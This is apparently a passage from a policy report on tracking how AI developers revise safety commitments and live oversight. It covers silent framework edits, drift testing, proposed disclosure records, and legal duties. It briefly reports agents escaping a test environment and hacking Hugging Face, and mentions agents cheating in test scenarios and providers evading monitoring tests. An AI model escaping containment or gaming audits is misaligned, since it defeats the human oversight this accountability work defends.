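The next step was to read the developer's account of each revision, usually a changelog or a blog post. A change counted as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It counted as partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, without explaining how it had changed. All other changes counted as silent.

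Google DeepMind only partly announced a change to its framework. One threshold had referred to AI progress accelerating, for example doubling, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement said that its threshold definitions had been sharpened, but did not mention that this one no longer included the doubling example or the dates.

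The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. It has two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 252 / 392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 118 / 392, or 30%.

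xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu left them out of both rates. Treating their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. A developer might loosen five security requirements and write only one sentence about making them more flexible. Counting each requirement separately gives five changes that readers can't fully identify, while counting by section gives only one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

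A long account of a revision can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision, version 3.0, was more than 14,000 words long, but 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced or only partly announced. One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, though eight revisions are too few to establish this.

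The clearest record is a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five smaller revisions. Zhu examined one of these redlines and found that it marked all five material changes. The written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Readers must still work out which edits matter and whether they weaken or strengthen a commitment.

### Announcements understate the weakening

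Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This share includes commitments that became both stricter and looser, which the coding rules counted as weakened. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. Developers also added 173 new commitments.

The table covers only the eight revisions with an account.

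| Type of change | All | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 57 | 69 | 61 |
| Strengthened | 54 | 26 | 12 | 16 |
| Newly added | 151 | 57 | 53 | 41 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

By the strict standard, 130 of the 187 weakenings of existing commitments (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of the 54 strengthenings (52%). Developers fully announced the other 57 weakenings and 26 strengthenings, so someone who relied on full announcements would count about 2.2 weakenings for every strengthening, when the texts contain about 3.5.

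The bias almost disappears if partial announcements count as visible. By that count, developers mentioned 126 weakenings and 38 strengthenings, so weakenings made up 77% of the visible changes, close to the true 78%. Developers apparently mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings more vaguely. A reader who checked every vague mention against the text would remove most of the bias. The pattern doesn't show that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may prefer to explain the parts they are proud of.

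Developers may have weakened a commitment even if the account of a revision doesn't mention it. The earlier versions in these eight revisions contained 361 commitments, of which developers weakened 187 and left about 120 materially unchanged. If an account contains no full announcement about a particular commitment, the chance that the developer weakened it is still 47% (130 of 278), compared with 52% before reading the account. If the account doesn't even hint at a change, the chance is 31% (61 of 197). These figures come mostly from major revisions. In the redlined revision, Anthropic weakened only four commitments and left 56 unchanged, so it's much more reassuring when the account of a minor update doesn't mention a commitment.

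### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, which led to one correction. Three fresh runs of the model repeated the whole task, and new instances recoded the 249 disputed entries without seeing the earlier codes. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50.

These two models' codes agreed closely with Zhu's on which changes were material, scoring 0.94 and 1.00 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on whether the developer had announced a change, scoring 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial, and both the strict rate and the visibility bias depend on that distinction. Still, the models' codes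 gave strict rates of 52% and 55% for the sample, not far from the 58% under Zhu's codes.

During the checks, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% as many changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Weakenings remained silent more often than strengthenings throughout the checks, and this held in seven of the eight revisions. In a standard test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats changes in the same revision as independent.

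Zhu was the only person who coded the texts. Every model coder was a version of Claude, and Anthropic's own framework supplied 165 of the 392 changes. Models from one family may make the same mistakes, even if they didn't favour Anthropic. A human coder who didn't know the hypothesis would be a better check.

### Written promises and live controls

A framework records what a developer has promised to do, while live oversight, such as filters, monitors and approval steps, affects what the system can do today. A developer can loosen a filter without changing any of its promises, or tighten its controls even as it weakens those promises.

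An outsider who followed only Anthropic's framework in 2026 would see the company weaken a promise but miss that it tightened its practice. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in the framework to pause training if a new model's abilities called for stricter security that was not yet ready. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to delay development while Anthropic had a significant lead over its competitors. When the company delayed pretraining in November, it probably went further than the new text required, since by Amodei's account no leading American company was far ahead of the others.

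Weaker promises still matter because they leave the developer freer to act differently next time. If Anthropic declines to pause in a similar situation next year, outsiders will have less ground to say it broke its word. The 75% figure is evidence of how firmly developers have bound themselves, but it can't be used to estimate how dangerous their products are. An oversight trajectory should therefore list written commitments separately from controls in use.

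### Keeping and comparing old policies

Outsiders can compare versions of a developer's policies without its permission. They can save dated copies, use software to mark the differences, judge which ones are material, and check whether the developer's announcement mentions them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, does this kind of work. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it describes Watchtower, its public dashboard for tracking changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. According to Zhu, Watchtower includes edits that companies did not announce.

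Researchers can find existing copies of the frameworks through METR's *Published company policies*, which lists dated versions. It includes nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023 onwards.

Version numbers don't reveal every edit, because developers sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version label. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but in March 2025 Meta deleted words from its framework's statement of scope. The framework had covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced capabilities, and after the edit it covered only those that exceeded them. An archivist can detect such edits by calculating a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. When a new download has a different hash, a person can look for the edit.

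Once a company withdraws an old version of a document, outsiders can compare it with the new one only if someone saved a copy. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, a document about its legal duties, but has withdrawn the three earlier versions. Without saved copies, readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't check that against the old text.

### Asking the same questions again

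Policy archives reveal nothing about a filter that a developer never describes in writing. To detect such a change, outsiders can send a system the same test questions at regular intervals. They might use 1,000 requests and record whether the system answers, refuses or asks for confirmation. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines a simple measure of drift between two versions:

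drift = requests whose outcome changed / all requests

Comparing a system's responses to the same requests over time can reveal changes that don't show up in its overall refusal rate. Suppose a system refuses 300 of the same 1,000 requests in both May and June, but in June it refuses 40 that it answered in May and answers 40 that it refused in May. The refusal rate is still 30%, but drift, the share of requests whose outcome changed, is 8%. Those 80 requests would show which subjects the developer had restricted and which it had opened up.

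Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, AI Watchman, and describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They used more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on social issues to repeatedly test OpenAI and DeepSeek models and OpenAI's separate moderation tool. They found that the system could detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones.

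A model can also restrict information without refusing, by giving a cautious, partial answer that leaves out what the user wanted. Dai and colleagues are particularly concerned about these "safe completions" because users may not realise that anything is missing. A count of outcomes would record an answer both before and after the change, so someone also has to compare the contents of the answers.

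### A test with 250 requests

Other tests look for any change in the system, whether or not it affects refusals. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for catching resellers that advertise one model and secretly supply a cheaper one. The method relies on the fact that a model asked to pick a number at random will choose some numbers more often than others, and that these numbers differ between models.

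The researchers asked five such questions 50 times each and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source, usually the developer's own service. The test raises an alarm if the two sets differ by more than chance should allow. It should wrongly flag about 5% of unchanged systems, its nominal false-alarm rate.

For each of four advertised models, the researchers tried the test on the genuine model and on 15 substitutes. It was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per test. But false alarms have little effect on that accuracy figure, because the genuine model was only one of the 16 cases. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged the genuine model 5% of the time would still score 99.7%.

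An outsider could adapt the method to track one service over time by comparing this week's answers with last month's. False alarms would matter much more in that case. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 a year, even if the developer changed nothing. If the outsider repeated the test after each alarm and acted only when the second test also raised one, this would fall to about one a year, provided the errors were independent.

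In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored real services in a similar way, using the probabilities that some services report for each possible next word. They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They contacted four providers about some of the earlier cases, but two did not reply and two declined to share details, so none of the changes was confirmed.

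A later method needs only the words a model produces. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the reply, so even a slight change to the model tends to make one of them clearly more likely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. They could match one of these changes directly to Together AI's public changelog, which stated that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

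Contracts may discourage such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either banned benchmarking or restricted competitive use broadly enough to cover it. Cohere earned the second-highest score for disclosure but explicitly prohibits benchmarking. A provider could also recognise the test questions and send them to an unchanged model, so testers may need to keep some questions secret.

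### Why a changed answer doesn't identify the cause

Suppose a chatbot explained how a lock works in May but refuses in June. The developer may have trained the model further, added a line to its instructions, made a classifier stricter, or begun sending such questions to a different model. The user would see the same refusal in each case, so they can't tell whether the developer repaired the model or tightened oversight of it.

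Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its instructions or settings. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format, their test raised an alarm at least 99% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, minor changes set off the alarm in at most 31% of tests. An alarm therefore means that something about the service has probably changed, but it doesn't show that the provider has replaced the model.

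Some changes in a system's behavior are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's computing infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. The faults went undetected for weeks, according to Chauvin and colleagues. An outsider who noticed the strange answers might have wrongly suspected a new policy.

Outsiders can narrow down the cause of a change by comparing the same model on different services. For example, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API does not include. If a request began to fail on Azure but still worked through OpenAI, the filter would be a likely explanation. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can run a copy on another computer. If the copy still gives the old answers under the same settings, the hosting service has probably changed something.

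A developer can tighten oversight without changing the chatbot's answers, for example by hiring more people to read flagged conversations, keeping records for longer, or lowering its threshold for calling the police. Outsiders who repeat the same test questions over time can detect many new restrictions and confirmation steps, but they can detect extra monitoring only if it leads the developer to block a reply or close their account.

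## Making oversight changes a public safety signal

Outsiders usually rely on the developer to tell them what monitoring was added, how many people use a system and why its oversight changed. In several of the earlier cases, they couldn't tell whether a system had become safer because they lacked one number, such as the miles driven on Autopilot or the catch rate of OpenAI's monitor. Developers already collect much of this information, and a standard public record could put it in one place.

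### One entry for an invented agent

Suppose a company sells an AI agent called Parcel that books and pays for hotels. The company finds in an audit that Parcel sometimes pays for the wrong hotel, so it makes Parcel ask before large payments. A useful record of this change would have ten fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Decided 3 March 2026, in force for all customers on 5 March |
| System version | Parcel 2.1, with the exact versions of its model and instructions |
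| Form of oversight | Confirmation: the customer approves each payment above €200 |
| Direction | Tightening |
| Users affected | All 3 million customers who let Parcel pay |
| Trigger | A routine audit found 12 wrong payments above €200 from December to February |
| Exposure | 2 million payments above €200 in those three months |
| Expected effect | At least 80% fewer wrong payments per million |
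| Measured effect | Added 10 September: 9 wrong payments in 6 million over six months, down from 6 to 1.5 per million (75%) |
| Condition for relaxing | For three months, fewer than 1 in a million of the large payments that Parcel proposes are wrong |

The rate of wrong payments fell by 75%. There were 12 in the first period and 9 in the second, which covered three times as many payments. A fall this large would happen by chance well under 1% of the time.

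The company has to state the expected effect before it has any results, because otherwise it could call any drop a success. Here it would have to admit that the approval step had slightly less effect than expected. Developers rarely set themselves clear limits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

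The condition for relaxing oversight applies to the payments Parcel proposes, before customers approve or reject them. Customers will catch some of the mistakes, so a low error rate among completed payments doesn't show that Parcel has improved. If the company removed the approval step on that evidence, the old problem could return.

Developers would probably resist publishing exposure more than any other part of the record. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) reports that concerns about competition and privacy make companies reluctant to disclose how people use their models. It also cites a precedent in which card companies continuously send anonymised payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which publishes it. An AI developer could likewise give a regulator exact usage figures and publish rounded ones.

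Each system also needs a first entry listing the oversight it had at launch, because later changes don't show how strict the controls were to begin with.

### Equal counts, opposite readings

Two agents can have the same number of oversight tightenings and incidents even though one is becoming safer and the other more dangerous.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tightenings during the year | 3 | 3 |
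| Serious incidents, first and last quarter | 40, then 40 | 40, then 40 |
| Actions, first and last quarter | 10 million, then 40 million | 10 million, then 8 million |
| Incidents per million actions | 4, then 1 | 4, then 5 |
| Triggers | three different faults, found by the developer's audits | one fault, reported by customers three times |
| Usual delay before the change | 3 days | 6 weeks |

Agent A's developer looks for faults and acts quickly, and each use of the agent carries a quarter of the earlier risk. Agent B's developer waits for complaints. Its first two measures evidently didn't solve the problem, and the third may not have either. Compared with the start of the year, an outsider should be more willing to use Agent A and less willing to use Agent B.

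### Why a developer might hide a tightening

If customers, investors and journalists treat every tightening as an admission of failure, a developer may do better by keeping quiet. In purely commercial terms, it gains from hiding a tightening when:

cost of announcing > chance of discovery × cost if discovered

Suppose a developer would lose 4% of the year's revenue by announcing that it had tightened oversight, and 10% if the news came out some other way. If the chance of discovery is 30%, hiding the tightening has an expected cost of 3%, so the developer does better financially by hiding it. If better outside testing raised that chance to 60%, the expected cost of hiding it would rise to 6%, and the developer would do better to announce. Customers could also make announcing more attractive by reacting less harshly when a developer announces a tightening promptly and explains it.

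A developer that fears the publicity may put off adding a filter until a repair is ready. This delay can be more dangerous than secrecy, because a filter added quietly still protects users. If an agent causes 6 serious incidents a week and the filter would prevent 5 of them, waiting eight weeks means 40 avoidable incidents.

A developer could also make its record look better than it is. It might launch an agent that asks permission for ten kinds of action, knowing that four of the prompts are unnecessary, and then remove those four over the next year. The record would show that oversight was loosened four times and never tightened, as if the agent had steadily earned more freedom. This is hard to distinguish from sensible caution, because a careful developer may also start with more prompts than it turns out to need. One check is to ask the developer why it included each prompt at launch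 and what evidence justified removing it. If customers had rejected almost none of the actions in a year of prompts, and an audit found that they had been right to approve the rest, removing the prompt would be little evidence that the agent had improved.

### When silence should count as bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that companies can't hide bad news for long, even when no law requires them to disclose it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, contain versions of it.

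Suppose five developers have measured how often their agents cause serious harm, and the results are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 incidents per million actions. Customers know these five rates but not which developer has which. If every developer stays silent, customers assume the average, 3, for each. The developers with rates of 1 and 2 would look safer if they published, so they do. Customers then assume the average of the remaining rates, 4, for each silent developer. The developer with a rate of 3 therefore publishes too, which raises the assumed rate for the other two to 4.5, so the one with a rate of 4 also publishes. Only the developer with a rate of 5 stays silent, and customers can infer its rate from that.

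The argument depends on several conditions, and for oversight changes most of them fail:

- Customers have to know that each developer has the information. A silent developer may have found a serious fault, or it may never have looked.
- A developer has to be able to prove what it discloses. None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied lets outsiders confirm that the system in service is the one it tested.
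- Disclosure has to be cheap. A published trigger can become evidence in a lawsuit or a clue for attackers.
- Everyone has to agree on which news is good. A tightening can be bad news about last month's risk and good news about today's.

The first failure alone can stop the process. Suppose there's only a 50% chance that a developer has measured its rate, and customers can't tell which developers have. A silent developer could then be one that knows its rate is 4 or 5, or one that knows nothing and has an average rate of 3. Customers who reason correctly will assume a rate of about 3.4 for a silent developer, so developers that know their rate is 4 or 5 are better off staying silent.

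A law that required every developer to measure its incident rate, and to confirm publicly that it had done so, would remove this excuse and make silence about the result much more suspicious. Until then, outsiders should treat silence as mildly bad news, and as worse news when they know the developer has the data.

### Reporting without punishment in aviation

Aviation has decades of experience getting people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident after misunderstanding the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

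The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

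In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reports by aviation staff confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of incidents had surely not risen sixtyfold, so most of the new reports must have been about events that would previously have gone unreported. The increase is strong evidence that protection encourages reporting, but it doesn't show how much safer flying became as a result.

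AI regulators can copy this only in part. A pilot mainly fears the licensing authority, which can promise leniency, but an AI company also fears customers, investors and courts, whose reactions no regulator controls. A regulator could still waive its own fine for a prompt and complete report and impose a larger one for concealment. It would also have to make sure someone uses the reports. Stein and Dunlop note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standard corrective actions, which is a reason to record the trigger and the resulting change in the same entry.

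### Legal duties in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". A developer can also justify a revision without listing what it changed. In Zhu's sample, developers did not fully announce 60% of material changes in the three revisions made before the law took effect, and 67% in the five made after. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but there is no sign yet that it has made revisions easier to follow.

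California also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. The theft of model weights, for instance, counts only if it leads to death or injury. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the event did not meet the threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Even a reportable incident would not have produced a detailed public record, because the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

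Enforcement is another weakness. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders can check some compliance themselves when a company's promise is specific. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

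California's rules may soon become stricter. In an order of 18 September, the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The recommendations were due on 16 November. That month, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

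In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office each framework update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu objects that a vague line about a whole group of commitments would satisfy this duty. The public may see even less, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only when necessary to reduce risk.

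The code's incident rules are broader than California's. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for a first report that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The regulator must receive a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under EU law but warns that future incidents may not be.

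These rules for general-purpose models already apply, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, start later, on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems will therefore have little practical effect before then.

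| Duty | What sets it off | Deadline | Who gets the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, framework | a material modification | 30 days | the public |
| California, incidents | a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | the state |
| EU code, framework | an update | 5 business days | the AI Office |
| EU code, incidents | a serious incident | 2 to 15 days for the first report | regulators |
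| US vehicle recalls | a safety defect | 5 working days | the public |

Under all four AI duties, a developer can usually make a change such as adding an approval step to an agent without telling the public. The step changes the product, but the developer may not have changed its framework or had a reportable incident.

Vehicle recalls come closest to the ten-field record, and the regulator can investigate whether the remedy worked, as NHTSA did after Tesla's recall. But recall records usually leave out exposure, and the follow-up can take years. A recall also requires someone to decide first that the product has a defect, so an AI version would need to cover precautionary changes too.

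### Three proposals for closing the gap

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. Regulators could adopt this quickly, since developers already know what they have edited and the AI Office already receives each version from signatories. A redline would help, but in the one Zhu examined, the direction of two of the five material changes was unclear. A developer could also bury an important change among hundreds of trivial ones, so the list should put weakened commitments first. The proposal's main limitation is that it covers only written promises. To track live oversight, regulators would have to require a similar list for filters, monitors and approval steps.

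Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure, which would apply to the system in service:

- A capability trigger applies when a change makes the system much more capable, greatly alters what it refuses, or gives it a dangerous new ability. The developer would have to repeat its full safety evaluation.
- A drift trigger applies when the system's responses to a large set of test prompts change by more than a set amount. The developer would have to update its documentation.
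- A component trigger applies when the developer changes a part such as the instructions, a classifier, the routing or access to tools. The developer would have to log the change within a fixed time.

The component trigger matters most when developers tighten oversight, because they can add oversight without changing the average response much. Suppose a new filter blocks 12 of 1,000 test prompts, all of them about locks. This 1.2% change would fall below a 5% drift threshold, but the component trigger would still apply to the new filter.

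The list of components omits human review, how long the company keeps conversations and the threshold for calling the police. Regulators should add these because outsiders can't detect changes to them by testing. Regulators would also have to keep the log readable, because a company may adjust a classifier every day. One solution would be to log every change for the regulator, publish routine adjustments in a monthly summary, and give a separate public entry to any change that adds, removes or substantially alters a control.

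The third proposal, also from Abraham and Bucknall, is a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test systems in good faith for research, auditing or public policy. Most of the companies they studied have terms that could discourage such tests. In July 2025, for example, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under a clause against competing uses, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

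Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial motive and notify the company within a set time. A ban on commercial motives could exclude security firms, which do some of the best testing, so a rule against using the results to build a rival product would be better. Testers should be able to notify the company after they finish, because a company that knew about a test in advance could treat the testers' requests differently. Legal protection also means little if the company can close testers' accounts, so the law would also have to protect their access.

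If regulators could adopt only one of the three, the component trigger, extended to monitoring and human review, would probably add the most. It is the only one that would reveal changes outsiders could not otherwise discover. The safe harbour would make the resulting record more trustworthy, since developers would know that others could check it.

### Testing whether a tightening worked

The simplest test is to compare incidents per unit of exposure before and after the change, as in Parcel's entry. The developer must define and detect incidents the same way in both periods. If it adds an approval step and a better monitor on the same day, the step may prevent incidents while the monitor finds more of the remaining ones, and the recorded rate might not change.

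Chance can also make a useless measure look effective. Suppose an agent averages 6 incidents a month but happens to have 12 in June, so the developer adds an approval step. The agent would probably have about 6 incidents in July even if the step did nothing, but the developer could truthfully report that incidents had halved. A longer baseline, such as the whole previous year, greatly reduces this problem.

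How much a month without incidents reveals about safety depends on how often the system was used. If there are no incidents in *n* uses, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 1 million uses without an incident, an outsider can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 per million. To show in this way that the rate was below 0.1 per million, the developer would need about 30 million uses without an incident.

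Even a convincing fall in incidents may have a cause other than the new control. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) likewise argue that timing alone does not establish the cause of harm to users, and that researchers need suitable comparisons and repeated observations. A developer can create a comparison group by giving a new control to a random half of its users first. Suppose the incident rate falls from 6 to 2 per million in that half and from 6 to 4 in the other. Something else, perhaps a model update, has lowered the rate for everyone. The control seems to have cut the rate from 4 to 2, or by half, but a before-and-after comparison would have put the cut at two thirds.

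It would be wrong to withhold a control that might prevent deaths just to get a cleaner experiment. But many companies already introduce updates gradually, and if they chose at random who went first, they could compare those who had the update with those who were still a few days from getting it. When a fault is too dangerous for any delay, they can compare the affected function with a similar one that didn't change.

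Outsiders without access to incident data can test behaviour directly, for example by running an agent through a fixed set of scenarios and counting how often it cheats. To learn whether a particular tightening worked, they would have to run the same scenarios on the same product before and after the change, since a ranking of different systems wouldn't show this. They would also need enough runs, because a fall in the cheating rate from 8% to 4% could easily be chance with 100 runs each time but would be fairly convincing with 500.

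Testing a fixed set of scenarios may miss whatever the developer didn't think of. Skilled testers therefore search for weak spots, choosing each case based on the last result and stopping when they have seen enough. Testing this way breaks the assumptions of ordinary statistics, since someone who keeps checking for a significant result will eventually get one by luck. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating the test as a series of bets.

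Suppose a developer claims that its new filter blocks at least 90% of harmful requests of every common kind. A tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the filter blocks only 60% of some kinds. Each harmful request that gets through multiplies the stake by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each blocked request multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3. If the developer's claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whatever cases the tester picks and whenever the tester stops. Four failures and six successes bring the stake to 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or about 22, so ten well-chosen requests can be enough to reject the claim. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached firm conclusions with as few as 20 observations.

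Showing that the filter works is much harder than showing that it fails, because a few failures can disprove the developer's claim, but passing a targeted test doesn't prove that the system is safe everywhere. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing amounts to general robustness only if the tester's strategy would eventually find any serious weakness and the tester has a large enough budget. A public record of the control's measured effect should therefore include who tested the control and how hard they tried to make it fail.

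### Would a public record help attackers?

A detailed description of a filter could help people get around it. Even a bare announcement can help them, because it reveals that an earlier version had a weakness that other companies' products may still have. These risks are a good reason to leave out some details and delay others, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, since attackers who use the product regularly will run into a new filter anyway, while most customers will never notice it.

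California already lets developers withhold some information from published safety documents. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe in general terms what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could treat an oversight record similarly, immediately publishing the date, direction, form of oversight and number of users affected. It could describe the trigger in general terms until it had repaired the fault, but give the regulator the exact details from the start. The developer would also need a deadline for completing the public entry, because otherwise it might never publish those details.

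### Would developers game the score?

Developers would probably manipulate the record of tightenings if it became a single score. If a regulator rewarded them for having few tightenings, they would have a reason to hide some, and if it rewarded them for having many, they would have a reason to add trivial ones. Abraham and Bucknall expect a similar problem with their own thresholds, because a developer could keep its system stable on the test prompts while letting it drift elsewhere. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted testers secret ones, though they don't think this would solve the problem completely.

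Publishing the entries without a total would be better. Developers could still distort individual fields, such as by defining incidents narrowly or counting idle actions as exposure, but these distortions are easier to catch when people can check the entries against incident reports, outside tests and customers' experience.

Random audits would help too. Suppose a developer publishes 200 entries and 20 of them are false. An auditor who checks 20 entries at random against the developer's internal records has about an 89% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only two of the 200 are false, the chance falls to about 19%, so the auditor should also check every entry connected to a serious incident.
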